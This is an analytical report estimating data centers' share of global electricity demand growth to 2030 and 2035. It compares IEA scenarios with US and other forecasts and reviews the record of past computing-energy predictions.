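Data centers are part of world demand, so changing their growth also changes total growth. Each share below assumes that growth in all other uses stays fixed.

Down To Earth reports that the IEA's *Electricity 2026* projects global electricity demand to grow by 5,400 TWh from 2025 to 2030. Subtracting the Base Case's 460 TWh of data center growth leaves 4,940 TWh for other uses. For 2025 to 2035, subtracting 708 TWh of data center growth from the outlook's total of 10,000 TWh leaves 9,292 TWh.

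| Case | Data center use in 2030 | Share of growth, 2025 to 2030 | Data center use in 2035 | Share of growth, 2025 to 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headwinds | 833 TWh | 6.6% | 942 TWh | 4.7% |
| High Efficiency | 868 TWh | 7.2% | 1,013 TWh | 5.4% |
| Base | 945 TWh | 8.5% | 1,193 TWh | 7.1% |
| Lift-Off | 1,008 TWh | 9.6% | 1,637 TWh | 11.0% |

The range in data centers' share of demand growth is three percentage points over five years and more than six over ten. Most of the difference arises between 2030 and 2035, when data centers account for 2.4% of demand growth in the Headwinds Case and 12.6% in the Lift-Off Case.

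Even in the Headwinds Case, data centers' electricity use nearly doubles by 2035. Data centers are the fifth-largest source of demand growth in all four cases, behind industry, cooling, transport and appliances, though their growth is close to that of appliances in the Lift-Off Case and to that of hydrogen in the Headwinds Case.

The outlook's figure of roughly 1,000 TWh for 2030 is almost the same as the figure in the Lift-Off Case from seven months earlier. If it reflects a higher central projection rather than rounding, and the gaps between the cases stayed the same, data centers would account for 7.5% to 10.5% of global electricity demand growth from 2025 to 2030. In the 2025 version of the Lift-Off Case, the share would be about 13%.

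The IEA's 2026 report also gives two ranges for data center demand in 2035: 942 to 1,637 TWh in its data table, and 700 to 1,700 TWh in a passage elsewhere. The wider range probably comes from the 2025 report's cases, which have a similar upper end. If demand rose to only 700 TWh, data centers would account for 2.3% of global electricity demand growth over the ten years. The table is more specific and more likely to be current, but the discrepancy makes the lower end of the range less certain.

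Demand from other uses would also change, and two likely changes would narrow the range. If a weak economy also cut growth in other uses by 10% in the Headwinds Case, data centers would account for 7.3% of demand growth to 2030 instead of 6.6%. In the Lift-Off Case, faster economic growth from AI could increase electricity use elsewhere, which would lower data centers' share.

The summary of the IEA's report gives that boost as 1% to 4% of global energy demand in 2035, but the chapter gives 0.9% to 2.6%. The chapter's range for the boost to economic output is 1.3% to 3.8%, which rounds to 1% to 4%, so the summary may include the output range by mistake. If electricity demand rose by 2.6%, other uses would add about 1,000 TWh more by 2035, and data centers' share in the Lift-Off Case would fall from 11% to about 10%.

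Energy policy could lower the bottom of the range for data centers' share of demand growth. In the 2025 outlook, electricity demand rises by around 40% by 2035 in two scenarios and by more than 50% in the Net Zero Emissions by 2050 (NZE) scenario, according to Argus Media's *Age of electricity has arrived* (2025). A 50% rise from the 2024 level would mean growth of about 12,900 TWh between 2025 and 2035. Data centers would then account for 3.6% of that growth in the Headwinds Case and 8.6% in the Lift-Off Case.

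The IEA doesn't attach probabilities to the cases, so the chance of a share outside these ranges is unknown.

### What the model can and cannot show

Counting servers avoids the problem of speculative grid requests, because servers are expensive and have to be manufactured. Data center requests in Texas alone amount to twice the capacity of all the world's hyperscale and rented data centers, but chip production limits how many of those sites companies could fill with AI servers. The model is therefore well suited to ruling out extreme growth over the next few years.

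The IEA's modeling is much less informative about the 2030s. The IEA relies on industry projections that cover about five years, and it calls its 2035 figures exploratory. Nobody has ordered most of the servers that will be running in 2035, and many of the AI products that will run on them don't exist yet.

Shipments also don't show when servers start using electricity. If chips arrive before a site has power, they sit unused, and a model that assumes prompt installation will overestimate demand. Long waits for grid connections make this more likely.

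The cases barely vary how heavily servers run, which is a larger omission. Data centers' average load is between 48% and 50% of installed capacity in every case, for both 2030 and 2035. In the Base Case, each additional percentage point of load adds about 20 TWh to demand in 2030. If the average load were 58% instead of 48%, data centers would use almost 200 TWh more, which is larger than the 175 TWh difference between the Headwinds and Lift-Off cases. Their share of global electricity demand growth from 2025 to 2030 would then be nearly 12%.

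The load could rise because agents can work through the night, when people send few requests. It could also fall if companies install more servers than their customers need. If the IEA has been underestimating the load, data centers also used more electricity in 2025 than it estimated, so the effect on growth is smaller than if the load rose after 2025. Underestimating the load by ten percentage points in both 2025 and the projected year would raise data centers' share of global demand growth to only about 10%.

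Independent data on data center demand are scarce. The IEA's *Data centre modelling approach presentation* (2025) cites IDC for data on both installed equipment and its operating characteristics, so mistakes in one firm's data could affect several parts of the calculation. The 2026 report draws on more sources but still relies largely on US estimates.

Technology companies could fill many of these gaps. Several have published the energy use of an average text query, but text queries account for very little of total energy use. None has published how much of its planned capacity will go to training, video, agents and other work. The IEA has asked for more systematic disclosure of energy use. The most useful figures for estimating data centers' share of demand growth would be each site's installed capacity and metered electricity use, which together give its average load.

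## Other forecasts and the record of past ones

Other researchers' estimates imply that data centers will account for 2% to 15% of the growth in world electricity demand between 2025 and 2030, compared with 9% to 10% by the IEA's figures. The highest estimates come mostly from US studies that forecast much faster growth in the US than the IEA does. Among past forecasts, widely quoted warnings in 1999 and 2015 greatly overestimated computing's electricity use, while a leading US laboratory underestimated it in 2016.

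### Five estimates for 2030

*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024 and will use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of the country's electricity. The report, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, counts servers and multiplies by the power each one uses. This method originated at the laboratory, and the IEA uses a similar one. The 2030 estimate falls to 521 TWh if every uncertain assumption is set low and rises to 843 TWh if every one is set high. The IEA's figure for the United States in 2030 is lower, at about 430 TWh.

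Smith and colleagues link this gap to different assumptions about shipments of servers and AI chips. But AI chip shipments grow at nearly the same rate in both projections. In the Berkeley projection, yearly shipments rise from just over 7 million in 2024 to 19 million in 2030, about 18% a year. In the IEA's April 2026 projection, they rise 2.2-fold in five years, about 17% a year. Unless the two projections start from very different shipment levels, much of the gap probably comes from how many chips end up in the United States and how much power each one draws.

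Companies such as Google and Meta design some of their own AI chips, and these custom chips made up 27% of shipments in 2024. Smith and colleagues assume that all of these chips go to American sites, although Google also sells computing time on its chips in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Hong Kong. If US sites installed 15% fewer AI chips than forecast, they would use 578 TWh in 2030.

The most important assumption is how much of their computing capacity AI servers use when answering users' requests. In the reference case, these servers run at 20% of capacity in 2030 and draw 20% of their rated power when idle. Raising both values to 30% adds 133 TWh of electricity use with the same number of servers.

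*Powering Intelligence*, by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), projects that US data centers will use 380 to 790 TWh in 2030, up from 177 to 192 TWh in 2024. EPRI, a US research organization that serves the electricity industry, adds up the sites in each state that are operating, under construction or announced, then varies its assumption about how many of the planned sites developers will complete.

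Electricity use grows faster than capacity in these scenarios. At the low end, computing capacity rises from 35–44 gigawatts in 2024 to 56 gigawatts in 2030, an increase of 27% to 60%, while electricity use roughly doubles. Electricity use therefore depends on how fully companies use their sites as well as on how many they build.

EPRI's figures include cryptocurrency mining, which Smith and colleagues exclude. The difference seems to matter little, since EPRI's estimate for 2024 is no higher than Berkeley's.

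*Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) projects electricity use company by company. The six largest operators used about 118 TWh in 2024 and would use 239 to 295 TWh by 2030. To check this against the IEA's total of 945 TWh, the paper assumes that hyperscale sites use 70% of all data center electricity and that the six companies account for 40% of that. The six would then use 265 TWh of the IEA's total, which is near the middle of the projected range.

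Applying the same assumptions to the company projection gives a world total of roughly 850 to 1,050 TWh in 2030. For 2024, the assumptions give about 420 TWh, close to the IEA's 416 TWh. The 2030 total would be lower if the six companies grow faster than the rest of the industry, as they might if AI work stays concentrated among them.

*Computing at Sea* (2026) cites a much higher forecast from the market research firm ABI Research, which projects that data centers' electricity use worldwide will rise from 683 TWh in 2024 to 1,479 TWh in 2030. The difference comes entirely from ABI's higher estimate of how much electricity data centers already use. Its projected growth rate of about 14% a year is slightly below the IEA's, and the same growth from the IEA's starting figure of 416 TWh would lead to only about 900 TWh in 2030.

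The evidence on that point favors the IEA. In *Data Centre Energy Use*, Kamiya and Coroamă (2025) reviewed more than 100 publications, rated the quality of their methods, and collected electricity data from 60 of the largest operators, which they estimate cover at least three-quarters of the market outside companies' own server rooms. They concluded that data centers worldwide used 300 to 380 TWh in 2023. The IEA's figures imply about 360 TWh for that year. ABI's growth rate implies about 600 TWh, which is higher than any 2023 estimate in the studies that Kamiya and Coroamă rated above "low."

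Kamiya and Coroamă's projection for 2030 is lower than the IEA's. They expect AI to use 200 to 400 TWh, or 35% to 50% of all data center electricity. Dividing the low AI figure by the low share and the high figure by the high share gives a total of about 570 to 800 TWh. Data centers already used 485 TWh in 2025, close to the bottom of that range. Reaching only 570 TWh in 2030 would require growth to slow from 17% a year to about 3%. Reaching 800 TWh would require growth of about 10.5% a year, which is more plausible if investment weakens.

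The table converts each estimate into a share of growth in world electricity demand. For the US studies, it replaces the IEA's 430 TWh with each study's figure and leaves the figures for the rest of the world unchanged. In every row, all other electricity uses add 4,940 TWh between 2025 and 2030.

| Estimate | Method | Scope | Use in 2030 | World data center total in 2030 | Share of world growth, 2025 to 2030 |
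|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, April 2026 | Equipment counts | World | 945 TWh | 945 TWh | 8.5% |
| Smith and colleagues | Equipment counts | United States | 649 TWh (521 to 843) | about 1,160 TWh (1,040 to 1,360) | 12% (10% to 15%) |
| Blanford and colleagues | Construction projects | United States | 380 to 790 TWh | about 900 to 1,300 TWh | 8% to 14% |
| *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* | Company projections | Six operators | 239 to 295 TWh | about 850 to 1,050 TWh | 7% to 10% |
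| ABI Research | Market forecast | World | 1,479 TWh | 1,479 TWh | 12% |
| Kamiya and Coroamă | Review of AI studies | World | about 570 to 800 TWh | about 570 to 800 TWh | 2% to 6% |

The Berkeley row may be somewhat too high. If some of the custom chips that Smith and colleagues assign to the United States are in Europe or Asia, the IEA's figures for those regions may already include them, and the table would then count their electricity twice.

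US forecasts vary even more widely than the table suggests. *Estimating data center water use* (2026) reports that EPRI compared nine recent projections for 2030, which ranged from 235 TWh to over 1,000 TWh. Using those two extremes for the US in the same calculation gives data centers 5% to 17% of world demand growth.

### A higher forecast with a lower share

Smith and colleagues expect US data centers to add far more electricity demand than the IEA expects, but to account for a smaller share of the country's demand growth. In their reference case, data centers add 457 TWh between 2024 and 2030, or 33% of US growth. The share is about 48% in the IEA's figures.

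The difference comes from the total. For other electricity uses, Smith and colleagues rely on a forecast by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees the reliability of the continent's grids. It implies that those uses will add 926 TWh in six years. The IEA's figures imply only about 260 TWh over the same period. Combining the two sets of numbers shows how much this matters:

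| US growth, 2024 to 2030 | Other uses add 926 TWh | Other uses add about 260 TWh |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers add 457 TWh (Berkeley) | 33% | 64% |
| Data centers add about 243 TWh (IEA) | 21% | 48% |

The reliability forecast looks high because it implies that demand outside data centers will grow by about 3.6% a year. In 2025, growth in that demand added only about 1% to total US demand. Some of the 926 TWh may also be data center demand, because utilities may expect more data center use than Berkeley does. Any excess would be counted under "other uses", making the data center share too low. A third is therefore probably a low estimate of the US share if data centers grow as fast as Berkeley expects.

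### How the IEA's figures have changed

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2024* treated data centers as a fairly small source of growth in electricity demand to 2030. Six months later, in April 2025, the agency published *Energy and AI*, its first comprehensive analysis of the subject. The IEA's central figure for 2030 has changed little since.

| IEA publications | Data center use in 2030 | Growth in world electricity demand |
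|---|---|---|
| *Energy and AI*, April 2025 | 945 TWh | Roughly 900 TWh a year to 2030, implied by a share just under 10% |
| *World Energy Outlook 2025*, November 2025 | About double the level at the time | Almost 1,000 TWh a year to 2035 |
| *Electricity 2026* and *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, early 2026 | 945 to 950 TWh | About 1,080 TWh a year to 2030 |
| Mid-year update, July 2026, and *World Energy Outlook 2026*, November 2026 | Roughly 1,000 TWh | About 1,050 TWh a year to 2027, and more than 1,000 TWh a year over the next decade |

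Revisions to data center use and world demand growth have had nearly offsetting effects on data centers' share of that growth. If data centers reached 950 TWh in 2030 and world demand grew by 1,000 TWh a year from 2025, their share would be 9.3%. The faster demand growth in *Electricity 2026* lowers it to 8.6%. Raising data center use to the latest outlook's 1,000 TWh then brings it to 9.5%, though rounding could account for much of that increase.

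The IEA's projection for AI-focused data centers has been just as stable. In April 2025 it expected their electricity demand to more than quadruple by 2030, as PV Tech reported. A year later it expected their electricity use to more than triple between 2025 and 2030, after growing 50% in 2025. Tripling after a 50% rise is a 4.5-fold increase, so the newer projection matches the older one but starts later.

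The stability of the IEA's forecast doesn't show that it is right. During much of the same period, EPRI raised its projections for US data centers by about 60%. EPRI attributes the increase mainly to a surge in projects that developers had announced or begun building. The IEA saw a similar surge but judged that shortages of chips, equipment and grid connections would offset it.

### The warnings of 1999 and 2015

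Forecasts that computers would overwhelm the power supply are older than the AI boom. In a 1999 *Forbes* article, "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming," Peter Huber and Mark Mills claimed that the internet already used about 8% of US electricity and that the digital economy could take half of it within a decade. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory then examined the equipment itself and found that all US office, telecommunications and network equipment used about 3% of the country's electricity.

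Computers and telecom networks were using nowhere near half of US electricity when the decade ended. US data centers used 58 TWh in 2014, about 1.5% of the country's electricity, according to Berkeley Lab. That figure excludes personal computers and telecom networks, which the 1999 warning included, but adding them would still leave the total far below half.

A similar warning spread in the late 2010s. Kamiya and Coroamă quote the headline "Tsunami of data could consume one fifth of global electricity by 2025." A fifth of the world's electricity that year would have been about 5,600 TWh. Data centers used 485 TWh, or 1.7% of the total, though the headline also covered networks and devices. A 2015 paper by Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler projected that data centers could use as much as 1,200 TWh in 2020. Later estimates put actual use at around 200 TWh.

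Many of the worst forecasts were based on a proxy for computing, usually internet traffic, and combined its expected growth with an assumed improvement in energy efficiency. Small errors in either rate compound quickly. If traffic grows by 30% a year for ten years, it reaches almost 14 times its starting level. Electricity use then rises 2.7-fold if the energy needed per unit of traffic falls by 15% a year, but by only 15% in total if that energy falls by 22% a year.

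Kamiya and Coroamă's review shows that this method has distorted estimates of data centers' electricity use. Every study they rated "low" for quality used it, and those studies' central estimates for 2023 averaged 1,013 TWh, about three times the 335 TWh average of the studies rated "high". Whether the researchers came from universities, companies or governments was a poor guide to quality. The two reviewers relied on their own judgment because they found no objective scoring system that could handle such different studies. They rated the studies separately and then reconciled their ratings.

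The reviewed studies project that data centers will use between just over 200 TWh and nearly 8,000 TWh of electricity in 2030. The upper figure would be almost a quarter of all the electricity the IEA expects the world to use that year, so it is useless for estimating data centers' share of growth.

### Eight years of almost flat demand

The best-known correction to the high forecasts came from Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (*Science*, 2020). They counted equipment and found that the world's data centers used about 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, an increase of only 6%. Computing work rose to about six and a half times its starting level over the same years, so the electricity needed for each unit of work fell by about 20% a year.

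New servers did more work with the same power, and companies learned to run many separate programs on one machine, so fewer servers stood nearly idle. At the same time, work moved from small company server rooms to large cloud sites, where cooling each server takes much less electricity.

Data centers added about 11 TWh of electricity demand over those eight years, while world demand grew by hundreds of terawatt-hours every year. Their share of the growth was well under 1%.

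The flat period also led forecasters to underestimate growth. In 2016, Berkeley researchers projected that US data centers would use about 73 TWh in 2020, barely more than their estimate for 2014. Use had already reached 76 TWh in 2018, according to *AI for AI* (2026), and it kept rising. Arman Shehabi, who worked on both the 2016 report and its 2024 successor, told Berkeley Lab that the industry had changed greatly between the two. Careful equipment counts measured current use much more accurately than traffic extrapolations, but the forecasts based on them missed the coming rise.

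### How the pattern broke

Growth returned before the current AI boom was fully under way. US data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, more than twice as much as in 2018. Kamiya and Coroamă estimate that data centers worldwide used 300 to 380 TWh in 2023, which is 46% to 85% above the *Science* paper's figure for 2018. The four largest operators more than tripled their electricity use over those five years, from around 35 TWh to over 110 TWh. Part of that increase came from computing that other companies had previously done in their own buildings.

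The IEA estimates that data centers added about 125 TWh to electricity demand in the two years after 2023, more than ten times what they had added from 2010 to 2018. Their share of world demand growth rose from under 1% to about 6%.

Some of the savings that had kept demand flat were hard to repeat. A company can move its servers into an efficient cloud site only once, and when cooling already uses little electricity, there is little left to save. The power that AI servers draw in a given space also rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects it to rise another fourfold by 2027.

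### The case that current forecasts are too high

Skeptics have good reason to doubt forecasts of rapid growth, given the record of past ones. Their most common objection today is that developers will never build many of the data centers they propose, partly because some grid requests are duplicates. Blanford and colleagues agree, and advise treating announced capacity as an indicator of developers' plans, not as a forecast of near-term peak demand.

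Grid operators also forecast less new demand than customers request. ERCOT, the Texas operator, forecast 33 gigawatts of new demand from AI data centers in 2025, according to *AI for AI*, while large users had requested more than 230 gigawatts by January 2026. The objection weakens the top of EPRI's range, which depends on projects still in early planning. It does little to weaken the IEA and Berkeley projections, because both count servers that manufacturers ship or expect to ship.

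Server forecasts can be too high as well. Smith and colleagues compared successive editions of the market data they buy and found that forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030 had fallen by as much as half, while forecasts of revenue from the chips had risen. Manufacturers are selling fewer, more powerful and more expensive chips, so lower shipments don't mean a proportional drop in electricity use. Berkeley's updated projection for 2028 is 464 TWh, still in the middle of the range it published in 2024.

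Another argument is that efficiency could hold demand down again, as it did after 2010, but better buildings alone would not be enough. If every site in 2030 matched the PUE of 1.13 that hyperscale sites already achieve, instead of the average of 1.29 in the IEA's central projection, data centers would use about 830 TWh that year instead of 945, or 12% less. That would still be 70% more than in 2025, and data centers would account for 6.5% of world demand growth.

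The remaining savings would have to come from chips and software, and so far companies have mostly used those savings to offer more AI.

A fall in investment is the most serious threat to the high forecasts. Smith and colleagues leave this out of their scenarios, along with changes in supply chains, regulation and the availability of grid power, because including them would require speculation. Their range of 521 to 843 TWh therefore reflects uncertainty about equipment, assuming the current expansion continues, and a slump could push demand below it. In the IEA's Headwinds Case, which allows for weaker investment, data centers still account for 6.6% of global electricity demand growth to 2030.

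### The case that they are too low

The two US studies are the strongest evidence that the IEA's projection is too low. They use different methods, and most of both ranges lies above the IEA's 430 TWh. Even the lowest estimate in the Berkeley study exceeds the IEA's figure by more than 90 TWh.

Spending supports the same conclusion. The IEA finds that five technology companies now invest more each year than the world invests in oil and gas production. If AI agents and video tools keep servers busier than expected, electricity use could also rise without more spending on equipment, as Berkeley's 133 TWh adjustment shows.

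The IEA replies that companies can't buy equipment that manufacturers are unable to deliver, however much they spend. The 649 TWh in Smith and colleagues' reference case, for example, would require 148 gigawatts of grid connections by 2030 if data centers used half of their connected capacity on average. The United States would have to add more than 17 gigawatts of connections every year, and the study doesn't test whether grids could manage that.

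S&P Global described an EPRI analysis that found US power demand from AI could exceed 50 gigawatts by 2030. This does not conflict sharply with the IEA's forecast, since the agency expects total US data center capacity to grow by 48 gigawatts between 2025 and 2030. Individual projects show how uncertain such forecasts are. S&P Global listed one planned project of up to 5 gigawatts and noted that its backers might already have canceled it.

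The evidence suggests a somewhat higher share for 2030 than the IEA's figures. Two separate methods for the United States give higher estimates, and the very low estimates were made before the rapid growth of 2025. But shortages make the top of the US ranges unlikely. Even a share of around 12% would require the United States to follow Berkeley's reference case while the rest of the world followed the IEA's projection.

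Chip forecasts are of little use for estimating data centers' electricity use in 2035. Smith and colleagues note that these forecasts become especially uncertain beyond the period that customers' orders cover, which is six months to two years. Kamiya and Coroamă advise against projecting data center electricity use more than five years ahead.
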